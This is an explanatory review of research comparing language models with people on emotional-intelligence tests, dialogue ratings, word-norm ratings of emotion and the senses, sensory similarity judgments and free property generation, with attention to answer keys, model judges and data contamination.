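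The answer keys may also be part of the problem. In one item, someone moves to a big city for a job and tries hard to fit in, but colleagues stop talking when they walk in. The keyed emotion is loneliness. "Desolation" and "dejection" are also among the 62 options, but a model that chose either would get no credit. In another item, the user is best man at a wedding and saw the groom behave promiscuously at the bachelor party. The bride asks whether anything was wrong. The keyed answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if her serious doubts persist. Suggesting that she talk to the groom directly is marked wrong, though many sensible people would choose it. Errors like these add noise to the scores, which pushes a correlation towards zero.

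Of the five keyed tasks, only handling awkward social situations had scores that rose with the dialogue ratings. Its rank correlations with those ratings were 0.54 in English and 0.67 in Chinese, while the other four tasks had negative correlations in both languages. In English, Kimi K2 ranked first on this task, GPT-5 eighth and Qwen3 last, the same as in dialogue. The reason may be that this task is the closest to conversation, since the model chooses what to say or do instead of naming a feeling. With nine models and five tasks, one such result could easily be luck, but it would be worth testing with more models.

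### The judge in FACET

Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than users or counsellors, compared the replies in the main test, and it was also one of the nine competitors. To choose the judge, Lv and colleagues had three psychological experts label replies to 75 questions, which gave 405 labels, and measured how well several models agreed with the experts. GPT-5 agreed with them slightly more than Gemini overall (a kappa of 0.67 compared with 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less about which replies sounded natural (0.43 compared with 0.57). Lv and colleagues chose Gemini because its agreement was more even across the five qualities.

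They also hid the models' names and had Gemini judge each pair in both orders. Gemini doesn't seem to have favoured itself much, since it came seventh in English and third in Chinese. But two features of this judge matter for GPT-5's low rank.

The first is that GPT-5 did worst on naturalness, which is also where the judge agreed least with the experts. In English, GPT-5 came last for naturalness (604) and for matching the user's tone (653), but second only to Kimi K2 for helping the user cope (1,474 and 1,602). Its advice was good, and its low overall rating came mostly from its manner.

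In one Chinese example, a woman had taken the day off to prepare an anniversary dinner. Her husband came home late without a gift, although he had recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao, which ranked first in the Chinese dialogues, pointed out that contrast and asked what it had felt like to smile through the dinner. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication techniques and a list of possible solutions.

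The second feature is the scoring rules. The judge's instructions came from psychologists and marked down lists, stock phrases and too much information. An English reply of between 300 and 480 words also had to be clearly better than a shorter one to draw with it. These rules are reasonable for people in distress, and they correct for model judges' tendency to prefer long answers. But they also penalize any model that replies with a list of options, which some users would prefer, so GPT-5's rank partly reflects a decision about what a good reply looks like.

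*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) provides some independent support for Kimi K2's high rank. FACET's dialogues end after one reply, but this study followed users' moods over several turns, and a preview version of Kimi K2 kept the average mood highest. Models built for role-play did no better than general ones at keeping users in a good mood.

### 160 benchmarks and four models

The best evidence that test scores predict people's judgments comes from *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025). They tested four versions of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 Chat, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, each on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks. Many were multiple choice, including parts of MMLU.

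They also paid 2,104 people to compare the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5. There were 11,291 comparisons of single answers and 2,081 of longer conversations. At least three people judged each comparison on a scale from 1 (a strong preference for Llama 2) to 7 (a strong preference for GPT-3.5). The topics included recipes, facts, writing, code and advice.

Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with people's preferences. Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a formula to three of the models and used it to predict preferences for the fourth quite accurately. They conclude that cheap tests can replace much of the expensive human evaluation, but they warn against reading too much into results from only four models.

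That warning is important because each correlation has only four points, one for each model. Two unrelated rankings of four models have a 1 in 24 chance of agreeing perfectly. The 160 benchmarks all compare the same four models, so they are not independent checks. Schaeffer and colleagues report that three underlying dimensions account for the whole pattern of correlations, but four models can never produce more than three dimensions, whatever the tests measure.

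The four models also differ mainly in size. Larger models generally know more and follow instructions better, so they score higher on tests and people like their answers more. Almost any test that larger models do better on would then correlate with people's preferences, even if it didn't measure what people liked about the answers.

Two of the exceptions bear on emotion. Benchmark scores were mostly unrelated to people's preferences for language assistance, which included requests to change tone, such as making a curt message to a neighbour about parking sound friendlier. Social IQa, the source of the question about Ash, was also among the benchmarks with the weakest links to human preferences. CommonsenseQA was among those with the strongest, even though Palta and colleagues found the same share of disputed answer keys in both.

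The other exceptions were open questions and safety. Open questions also showed no clear link. Safety, which included attempts to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, showed a negative correlation, so models with better test scores did worse with the human judges. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead astray, or that the safety benchmarks are poor.

### How both results can be true

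FACET and the Llama 2 study are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose that a model's test score and its dialogue rating each have two parts: a general ability that affects both, and something specific to that test or to that style of conversation. Let σ² be the variance of general ability among the models in a comparison, and s² the variance of each specific part. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to ability, the correlation between test score and dialogue rating is

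r = σ² / (σ² + s²)

In an invented example where σ is 3 and s is 1, the correlation is 9/10, or 0.9. If the models are much closer in ability, with σ at 0.5 and s still 1, the correlation falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. It falls only because the models differ less in ability, since the test and the conversations are the same in both cases.

In the Llama 2 study, σ was large because the biggest model had ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The specific part was probably small, since one company trained all four models in much the same way. FACET compared nine leading models from nine developers, who each had their own idea of how a chatbot should talk.

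Scores on the STEU, the test with the unpleasant supervisor, show how much larger the first kind of difference can be. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), three small, early models scored close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options: Tiny Llama (1.1 billion parameters) scored 24%, Phi-2 21% and Falcon-7B 15%. The six models in Schlegel and colleagues' study scored between 72% and 85%. Users would almost certainly notice a difference in conversation between models 50 points apart. A gap of a few points between two models near the top could come from a handful of questions with debatable answer keys.

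The formula can explain a correlation near zero but not a negative one. If the −0.32 in FACET is more than chance, something must improve test scores while making replies worse. Lv and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards a model for answers raters approve of, which may teach it stock phrases of sympathy and tidy, cautious advice. But they compared finished products that differ in many ways, so their results can't identify the cause. Researchers could test this better by training copies of one model in different conversational styles and checking whether the scores stay the same while people's preferences change.

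FACET used a model to judge emotional conversations, and most of the thousands of human judgments in the Llama 2 study were about ordinary requests, such as how to make minestrone. Neither study measured exactly what someone choosing a chatbot for emotional support would want to know. Until a study collects human judgments of emotional conversations with a few dozen models, a low score on an emotional intelligence test is a good reason to reject a model, but a high score only makes it one of many candidates.

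## Do models rate words as people do?

Large language models rate how pleasant or concrete a word is much as people do, but they usually match people less well when rating how strongly a word relates to the senses or to bodily movement. One explanation is that models have no bodies. Other possible explanations are that the weaker models were too small or that the questions suited people better than programs. Some of the human ratings are also hard for anyone to match.

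### Why psychologists collected the ratings

Psychologists collected people's ratings of words, known as word norms, long before anyone used them to test language models. They mainly used them to design experiments on reading. People recognize emotional words faster than neutral ones, and concrete words faster than abstract ones, so a researcher studying the effect of emotion needs emotional and neutral words that are equally concrete. To find them, researchers often had to combine several sets of ratings from different groups of people.

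Scott and colleagues avoided that problem in the Glasgow norms by having the same people rate each word on nine scales. Their 829 participants came from the University of Glasgow community, had an average age of 22, and were mostly women. The 5,553 entries have ratings for valence, arousal, dominance (how much in control a word makes you feel), concreteness, imageability (how easily you can picture it), familiarity, the age at which people learned it, the size of the thing it names, and how masculine or feminine it seems. Ambiguous words have separate entries, such as *bank (money)* and *bank (river)*.

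The Lancaster norms grew out of the theory that understanding a word partly reactivates the experience of what it names. For example, magnetic stimulation of the brain's hand area speeds up recognition of *pick* relative to *kick*, and stimulation of the leg area does the opposite. To test such ideas on a large vocabulary, Lynott and colleagues had 3,500 online workers rate 39,707 words and short phrases. The workers rated how strongly they experienced each one through six senses and through actions with five body parts: the mouth and throat, the hand and arm, the foot and leg, the torso, and the rest of the head.

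These ratings differ widely between the senses. On the scale from 0 to 5, the average word scores 2.90 for vision but only 0.39 for smell and 0.32 for taste. Vision is the highest-rated sense for 74% of the words, and smell for fewer than 1%.

### Turning probabilities into a rating

Conde and colleagues asked each model the question that people had answered and used the probability-weighted average as its rating. If p(k) is the probability that the model gives to point k on the scale, then

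rating = Σ k × p(k)

For taste, k runs from 0 to 5. GPT-4o's rating of 4.49 for *lemon* could come from a probability of 0.51 for "4" and 0.49 for "5", since 4 × 0.51 + 5 × 0.49 = 4.49. Gemma-2-9B's rating of 0.01 could come from a probability of 0.99 for "0" and 0.01 for "1".

If the researchers had recorded only the most probable number, thousands of words would have shared six possible ratings. *Lemon* would have scored 4, the same as a word for which the model split its probability between 3 and 4. Asking for decimals solves this less reliably. In their practical guide, Conde and colleagues report that GPT-4o tended to give whole numbers even when they told it that decimals were allowed.

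Some companies don't reveal these probabilities, but a researcher can ask the same question several times and average the answers. Kriegmair and Wulff averaged five answers per word. This raised the correlation with people's ratings for all ten models they tested, by an average of 0.032 over a single answer at temperature 0.

### Results for eight models

Conde and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and six open models with 3 to 11 billion parameters on seven of the Glasgow scales and the six Lancaster senses. They left out the Lancaster ratings for body parts because the instructions for human raters included pictures, which most of the models could not process.

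The models agreed with people most on valence, arousal, concreteness, imageability and familiarity, less on dominance and gender, and much less on the senses. GPT-4o did best on both sets of norms, but it also did far worse on the senses than on emotion.

A weak model can fail even at rating how concrete words are. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated *bicycle* 6.81 and *bid* 3.42. Llama-3.2-3B rated them 4.73 and 4.50, barely distinguishing an object from an abstract act. GPT-4o rated them 7 and 2.96, a wider gap than in the human ratings.

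Conde and colleagues say that correlations should ideally be between 0.8 and 1.0, and call the results for the senses very poor. But people don't always agree that well with each other. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) had four OpenAI models rate each of 3,611 well-known words from the Lancaster norms ten times, and averaged the answers. To measure human agreement, they repeatedly split the human raters into two groups of ten and compared their ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations, with the Spearman–Brown correction in the last column.

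| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People, groups of ten | People, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Sensations inside the body | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
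| Vision | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

GPT-4's taste ratings correlate with people's at 0.47, the same as the correlation between the average ratings of two groups of ten people. This comparison slightly overstates how well GPT-4 does, because averages from only ten people are noisy. When the human figures are corrected for this noise, GPT-4 reaches 74% of the human ceiling for taste and between 80% and 84% for the other five senses. Taste is still its weakest sense, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw correlations.

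GPT-4o also tended to give higher ratings than people did, which correlations don't show. People gave *teatime* an average of 2.67 for taste and 1.29 for touch, while GPT-4o gave it 4.4 and 2.9. Across all the words, GPT-4o's average for touch was 2.26, compared with 1.21 for people.

### When most words score near zero

In that table, people agree least about taste. Yet Lynott and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96 for taste, the highest of the six senses. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent raters are, and like the Pearson correlation, it depends on the size of the differences between ratings, not just their order.

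Seven invented ratings show how far apart the Pearson and Spearman correlations can be:

| Taste, 0–5 (invented) | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| theory | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| cloud | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| mirror | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| sandal | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| river | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| soup | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| honey | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| **Pearson correlation** | | 0.99 |
| **Spearman correlation** | | 0.29 |

The model separates food words from all the others perfectly, but it ranks the five tasteless words in reverse order, which lowers the Spearman correlation far more than the Pearson.

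If you round these ratings to whole numbers, the two lists become identical. Conde and colleagues tried rounding on their real data, and it usually changed little. Rounding can't remove all the noise, though, because ratings of 0.4 and 0.6 still round to different whole numbers.

The Pearson correlation is more informative than the Spearman correlation for someone who wants to find the food words in a list. For taste and smell, a low Spearman correlation alone is weak evidence that a model can't distinguish things that have a flavour from things that don't.

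### Movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) included the body parts by describing them in words. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini on about 4,442 words that appear in both sets of norms. The models' ratings matched people's most closely for the Glasgow features, less closely for the senses and least closely for movement.

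They allowed for human disagreement by comparing the models with individual raters. For each feature, they asked whether a model's ratings resembled one person's ratings less than another person's did. A model passed if they found no sign that its ratings were less similar. The four models passed 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven Glasgow features, but only 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 did much better than the others, passing on all seven Glasgow features, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts.

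Scores for individual features overlap more than the three groups suggest. GPT-4's correlation with people's average ratings was 0.93 for both valence and concreteness, but 0.64 for arousal, partly because people disagree a lot about arousal. The correlation was higher for touch (0.76) than for arousal, and about the same for hand and arm movements (0.66).

Xu and colleagues also used all the ratings in a group to calculate how far apart each pair of words was, then correlated the models' distances with people's. They combined the ratings because words can be alike in one way but not in others. *Pasta* and *roses* both have a strong smell, but people place *pasta* closer to *noodles* once they take taste and appearance into account. For the OpenAI models, the correlation was a little lower for the senses than for the Glasgow features, and far lower for movement. For the Google models, it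 was about equally low for the senses and movement, so the three-step decline doesn't hold for every model and measure.

Newer models still seem to rate words differently from people. The ten models Kriegmair and Wulff tested, which include versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, had average correlations with people's ratings between 0.48 and 0.67 across 14 features. These features include humour and morality as well as five of the senses, so the averages aren't directly comparable with the earlier results. All ten are open-weight models with at most 235 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models of 2026 may do better.

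### Does training on images help?

To look for an effect of learning from images, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which learned from images and text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which learned only from text. They measured how closely people's ratings on each feature followed their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability and about zero for taste. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most in the features closest to vision, and closeness to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in the gains. For Gemini's gains over PaLM, the figure was 26%.

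Conde and colleagues found no such benefit. Three of their models could process images, and these did no better on vision than the rest.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of images. GPT-4 is also much larger than GPT-3.5, with an estimated 1.76 trillion parameters compared with 175 billion, according to figures that Lee and colleagues cite. A larger model would probably improve most where the smaller one did worst. GPT-3.5 already had a correlation of 0.90 with human ratings for valence. In Lee and colleagues' tests, its correlations were −0.10 for touch and 0.36 for vision, and GPT-4's were higher by 0.80 and 0.33. Touch and vision are closely related, so greater size alone could have produced much of the pattern that Xu and colleagues found.

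The comparison by Conde and colleagues has the opposite weakness. Of their three models with image input, only Llama-3.2-11B was open. Meta built it by adding an image component to a Llama 3.1 text model and left the text model's weights unchanged, so any benefit from images was unlikely to show in its answers to text-only questions.

Lee and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-4o is more closely matched, though OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model. GPT-4o can also process sound and video, and its price suggests that it isn't much larger than GPT-4. Its correlation for vision was 0.44, well below GPT-4's 0.69, so more kinds of input didn't guarantee a better match. But both models had seen images, so this comparison can't show what images contribute either. Testing that would require training the same model twice, once with images and once without.

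### Is it the missing body?

Xu and colleagues argue that the pattern fits theories that tie meaning to bodily experience. People learn what a flower is partly by smelling and touching flowers, while a model has only descriptions. They suggest that movement is hardest for models because people rarely describe their movements in writing, and because knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than, for example, knowledge of colour does.

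The missing body is probably not the whole explanation, because text contains some information about the senses. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people's ratings can be predicted from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarize which other words a word tends to appear with. The researchers used vectors built only from text. They fitted a simple formula to convert the vectors into ratings, using nine-tenths of the words, then predicted people's ratings of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every word had a prediction. The average Spearman correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.62 across the six senses and five body parts.

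Vision scored highest, at 0.78, so text carries a good deal of information about what things look like. Taste scored lowest, at 0.39, but this may reflect the ratings as much as the text, because taste again has the most words rated near zero, with over 80% below 1. For *breakfast*, people's average taste rating was 4.5 and the predicted rating was 3.04, which is too low but far from zero.

Size also matters a lot. GPT-3.5's ratings of touch had no useful relation to people's, while GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.70, even though neither model has a body. Lee and colleagues also found no sign that GPT-4 did worse on rare words, and only a tiny effect for the other three models. They had reasoned that a model that learns from text should do worse on rare words because its training data contains less about them.

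The wording of the question may also affect the ratings. The Lancaster question asks how strongly "you" experience something. When Xu and colleagues put it to a model, the model kept replying that it had no biological body, so they asked about "human beings" instead. Conde and colleagues kept "you" and required a number. Gemma's rating of 0.01 for *lemon* might therefore accurately describe Gemma, which has never tasted anything, without reflecting what it has learned about lemons. However, GPT-4o was asked the same question and answered as a person would.

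Changing "you" doesn't always help, though. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, told GPT-4o-mini to answer as a native speaker of English and asked how strongly "the concept is experienced" by seeing. The model's vision ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. Lee and colleagues gave the same version of the model the original human instructions and found a correlation of 0.33. The two studies also had the model rate different words, and Wu and colleagues took one answer per word instead of averaging ten, so the prompt's wording may not be the cause of the difference. Still, a difference of 0.41 for one model is larger than many of the differences between models in these studies.

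Not having a body may well limit what models can learn, especially about movement. Even GPT-4 fell short of individual people on most body parts. The results for vision and touch are much weaker evidence of such a limit because they vary so much with the model and the method.

### Could the models have memorized the ratings?

Anyone can download the Glasgow and Lancaster norms, and AI companies collect much of their training text from the web. A model trained on these ratings could repeat that *lemon* scores 4.45 for taste, which would not show how it would rate a new word. Researchers call this problem data contamination.

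*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested whether 21 models had memorized four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could reproduce questions accurately, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a requested score. The study didn't cover word norms, which contain thousands of separate numbers and are probably harder to memorize than a short questionnaire.

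The practical guide by Conde and colleagues describes three ways to check for contamination:

- Search the training data, which is possible only for the few models whose developers publish it. One of them, OLMo 3.1, is among the ten that Kriegmair and Wulff tested.
- Compare the model with ratings it can't have seen, ideally ones the researchers have just collected themselves.
- Use statistical methods that estimate whether a model saw a particular text in training, though these can miss cases.

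Xu and colleagues repeated part of their test with other norms. GPT-4's correlation with these norms was lower, falling from 0.93 to 0.88 for valence and from 0.64 to 0.43 for arousal. The comparison shows how much the results depend on one set of questions and raters, but it can't rule out memorization because these norms were public too.

The poor results for the senses suggest that most models aren't just repeating memorized ratings. If GPT-4o-mini had memorized the Lancaster norms and used them to answer, it would not have scored −0.08 on vision. But contamination could still exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of feature. Scott and colleagues list 13 earlier sets of English norms that cover concreteness or imageability, while sets of ratings for the separate senses typically covered only a few hundred words before the Lancaster norms. A model is therefore more likely to have been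 trained on ratings of how concrete a word is than on ratings of how strongly it relates to smell.

The Chinese norms avoid the problem in one way, because word vectors can't store a table of ratings and the formula was fitted without the ratings it had to predict. The norms would also be useful for testing chatbots trained before the norms were released in 2026. But 2,571 of the 3,000 words come from earlier Chinese norms, and the new ratings correlate well with the old ones, so only the other 429 words would give a reasonably clean test.

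### Training a model on human ratings

Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of the desired answers. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words, using one example per word for each of the 11 Lancaster features (25,938 in all). They then tested the model on 1,572 other words.

The correlation with human ratings rose above 0.8 for seven of the 11 features. For touch, it rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the human taste ratings, which are nearly all close to zero and so give the model little to learn from.

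The improvement carried over between English and Dutch. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on Dutch ratings of the senses, reached 0.77 for touch on the English words. Its training included no ratings of movement, but the similarity between its map of the movement features and people's still rose from 0.105 to 0.345. Training on English ratings raised the map similarity for Dutch words from 0.125 to 0.641.

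The model had probably already learned from text most of what the 1,572 other things feel like to the touch, since ratings of 2,358 words seem unlikely to have taught it that. The rated examples probably taught it what the question means and how people use the scale. The word vectors support this explanation, because they also gave good predictions once a formula had learned from some human ratings. If so, models without this training score low partly because their ratings don't fully reflect what they have learned.

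Fine-tuning doesn't always help this much. In the practical guide, Conde and colleagues used it to raise the correlation with human familiarity ratings from 0.8 to 0.9. After fine-tuning on 2,000 human ratings, a model's estimates of the age at which people learn Spanish words agreed with people's ratings as well as people agree with each other. Fine-tuning added little for English words, perhaps because the model's training data already included the human ratings for them.

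Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o-mini on 800 multiple-choice questions about the senses. It learned much less about rating words than the copy trained on English ratings. On five of the 11 features it was no better than the original model, and for touch it reached only 0.53. They conclude that what a model learns from one kind of task transfers poorly to another. But this copy had about one-thirtieth as many training examples, which could explain some of the difference.

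If skills do transfer so poorly, a high score after fine-tuning is little help in predicting how a model will describe a meal or a piece of music. Companies could also train models on the published norms to improve their scores, so a leaderboard based on word ratings would need unpublished human ratings.

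## Do models compare sensations and describe concepts as people do?

Language models' judgments of how alike two colours, musical notes or household objects are come fairly close to people's. The models are much less like people when they describe an abstract concept in their own words, because they list more related words and fewer feelings than people do. A rating scale can't reveal this difference, since the question already names the feeling or sensation to consider.

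### How alike are two sensations?

Most people find it hard to describe the sound of a trumpet, but they can easily say that it is closer to a trombone's than to a flute's. Psychologists use many such comparisons to work out how people perceive a range of sounds, colours or tastes. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) compared similarity judgments from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those from people.

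The models worked from text. A colour, for example, appeared as a hex code, the six-character code that specifies a colour on a screen. According to Marjieh and colleagues' 2023 preprint, each prompt explained a scale from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (completely similar), gave three pairs with their human ratings as examples, and ended with a new pair to rate. Each model rated every pair ten times, and the researchers averaged the answers. The table shows the best of the three models for each kind of sensation.

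| Sensation | Items | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recorded speech sounds | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

For loudness and taste, the human data came from mistakes instead of ratings. If p(x,y) is how often people take x for y, the similarity of x and y is

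s = √[p(x,y) × p(y,x) / (p(x,x) × p(y,y))]

Suppose people recognize salt and a salt substitute 60% of the time each, and mistake each for the other 30% of the time. The similarity is then √(0.09 / 0.36), or 0.5.

The sensations with the highest correlations are also the easiest to describe with numbers. A model can probably judge loudness quite well by subtracting one decibel figure from another, but it can't compare the timbres of an oboe and a clarinet that way. The tests were also small, as ten flavours make only 45 pairs.

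Marjieh and colleagues collected the human ratings for pitch and consonants themselves, so the models can't have memorized them. Ratings from two groups of people correlated at 0.95 for pitch and 0.63 for consonants, and GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was 97% and 90% as high. The preprint gave the human figures as 0.90 and 0.46, which made GPT-4 appear to agree with people more than people agreed with each other. Applying the Spearman–Brown correction to the preprint's figures gives the published ones.

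Multidimensional scaling turns the similarity ratings into a map, placing similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour wheel, on which violet is next to red even though their wavelengths are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. GPT-3's pitch ratings produced a spiral. Each turn is one octave, so a note sits directly above the note with half its frequency. People hear these two notes as closely related.

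When Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 colour names instead of hex codes, the correlation between its judgements and people's only fell from 0.84 to 0.79. This suggests that GPT-4 didn't need to calculate the colour wheel from the amounts of red, green and blue that a hex code lists. The correlation was 0.77 when GPT-4 saw the colours as images, and 0.53 when it saw only words that people associated with each colour. For pitch, the researchers shifted every frequency slightly so that it no longer matched a standard musical note, and the correlation rose to 0.95.

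These results show that text contains a lot of information about how sensations relate to each other, but not that the model arrives at its ratings as a listener would. GPT-4 explained its ratings with terms from music theory, and mentioned octaves in 10 of the 13 comparisons where one frequency was double the other. Music theory describes what people hear, so a model that applies it will agree with listeners.

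Agreement was weaker when GPT-4 had to name colours. Marjieh and colleagues had people and models choose one of 15 names for each of 330 colours, and measured how similarly they grouped the colours (0 is chance and 1 is identical). In English, GPT-4's answers scored 0.59 against these people's answers, while answers from other people in two earlier laboratory experiments scored 0.73 and 0.75. *Turquoise* was the most frequent choice for 46 colours in GPT-4's answers and for 15 in people's. But in Russian, GPT-4 separated light blue from darker blue, as Russian speakers do.

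### The odd one out among everyday objects

How alike two things seem depends on what else you are thinking about. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato, milk and a table, where the tomato and milk go together because both are food. If you replace the table with wine, the milk and wine go together instead. In an odd-one-out test, people see three objects and pick the one least like the other two, so the third object supplies the context.

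In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this test to GPT-3.5 and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, an early Google model that accepts images. They used 1,854 objects, which can form 1.06 billion sets of three. Each model judged about 4.7 million of these sets, or 0.44%. The team compared the results with 4.7 million judgments that other researchers had collected from people online.

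They then looked for a small number of dimensions that could explain the choices. Each object gets a weight of zero or more on every dimension. To find how similar two objects are, you multiply their weights on each dimension and add up the results. If S(i,j) is that sum for objects i and j, the probability that i and j go together, leaving k as the odd one out, is

P = exp S(i,j) / [exp S(i,j) + exp S(i,k) + exp S(j,k)]

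Software adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the actual choices as well as possible. Here is an invented example with two dimensions:

| Weights (invented) | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| tomato | 2 | 0 |
| milk | 1 | 2 |
| wine | 1 | 2 |
| table | 0 | 0 |

The similarity of tomato and milk is 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2, and the table has a similarity of 0 with both, so the table is the odd one out with probability e² / (e² + 1 + 1), or 79%. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 5, and the tomato is the odd one out with probability 91%.

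Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions each for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, to match the 66 that earlier research had found for people. Many had an obvious meaning. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. Only people had separate dimensions for white, red and black, or for tubular and spherical shapes. The models had narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock, where people had broader ones, such as food. The missing colours are less surprising for GPT-3.5, which was given descriptions of the objects, than for Gemini, which was given pictures, as the people were.

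The 66 dimensions predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's choices, 63.4% of Gemini's and 64.1% of people's, compared with 33.3% for guessing. These figures only measure how well the dimensions summarize each group's own choices. Measuring how well a model agrees with people requires comparing their choices or the similarities calculated from them. For 48 of the objects, similarities based on the choices of Qwen2-VL, a small model that accepts images, correlated with people's at 0.70. The correlation was 0.51 for Llama 3.1, which accepts only text.

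*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found a gap between people and a text-only model. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B a description of each object and used its internal activity to calculate which objects were most alike, rather than asking it to choose. This predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices. The maximum possible was 67.7%, because people don't always agree with each other, so the result was a little over halfway between guessing and the maximum. The predictions were worst when people had chosen by colour or texture.

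Training on human choices narrows the gap between models and people. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, an image model trained on people's odd-one-out choices predicted 61.7% of new ones, against a maximum of 66.67%. But an image model without such training doesn't necessarily match people well. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and people agreed on only 47% of the sets of materials they compared.

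### Describing a concept freely

In a property generation test, the researcher gives a word, such as *sympathy*, and asks for the first things that come to mind. This leaves the content of the answer open, whereas in a similarity test the researchers choose what the model compares. Chlapanis and colleagues, whose work on noun ratings was described earlier, repeated two property generation studies with 21 models.

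The first study used 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties of each. Its instructions gave *hug, friends, joy, sun* as an example for *sympathy*. Each of these stands for one of the four categories that the researchers used to code the answers:

- sensorimotor: something people perceive with the senses (*hug*)
- social: a situation that involves several people (*friends*)
- internal state: a feeling, motive or thought (*joy*)
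- verbal association: a related word or another abstract idea (*sun*)

Each model answered ten times, matching the ten people who had described each word in the original study. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then sorted the models' answers into the categories. For each category, Chlapanis and colleagues calculated the share of answers to each word that fell into it and correlated the models' shares with people's across all the words. They then averaged the four correlations.

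The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.375, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.974. Newer and larger models did no better, with GPT-5.4 at 0.301, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.264 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.256. The models' answers correlated much more strongly with each other's than with people's, even though different companies had trained the models.

The main difference in content was in feelings and verbal associations:

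| | Internal states | Verbal associations | Sensorimotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | not compared here |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 35.2% |

Overall, the models gave sensorimotor answers in about the same proportion as people, but often for different words, so the correlations were low even for that category.

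The second study used 235 abstract words, about half of them emotion words. It asked for five clues that would help a partner guess each word, and sorted the clues into categories. The best correlation was 0.370, compared with a human ceiling of 0.924.

The coding probably doesn't explain the gap. Two of the researchers labelled 2,077 answers from three leading models by hand. They agreed on 68.9% of them, so the categories are not clear-cut, but using their labels instead of Gemini's changed the average correlation by only about 0.014. In the first study, the original researchers had coded the human answers, so different people coded the human and model answers. The participants in that study had also responded to German nouns, which were translated into English for the models, so a group of English speakers might not reach 0.974 either. But the second study gave a similar result, so these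 differences probably don't account for most of the gap.

Chlapanis and colleagues tried several other explanations:

- **Too few answers.** When they asked for 8 or 12 properties instead of four, internal states still made up at most 16.6% of the answers.
- **The wording of the request.** Asking the models to recall moments when they had personally experienced the word lowered all three leading models' correlations. Asking for what an ordinary person would write helped Claude Opus 4.6 most, raising its correlation to 0.343.
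- **One model standing in for many people.** Answers pooled from all 21 models reached 0.391.
- **No training on images.** Two Qwen models that accept images did slightly worse than their text-only counterparts.

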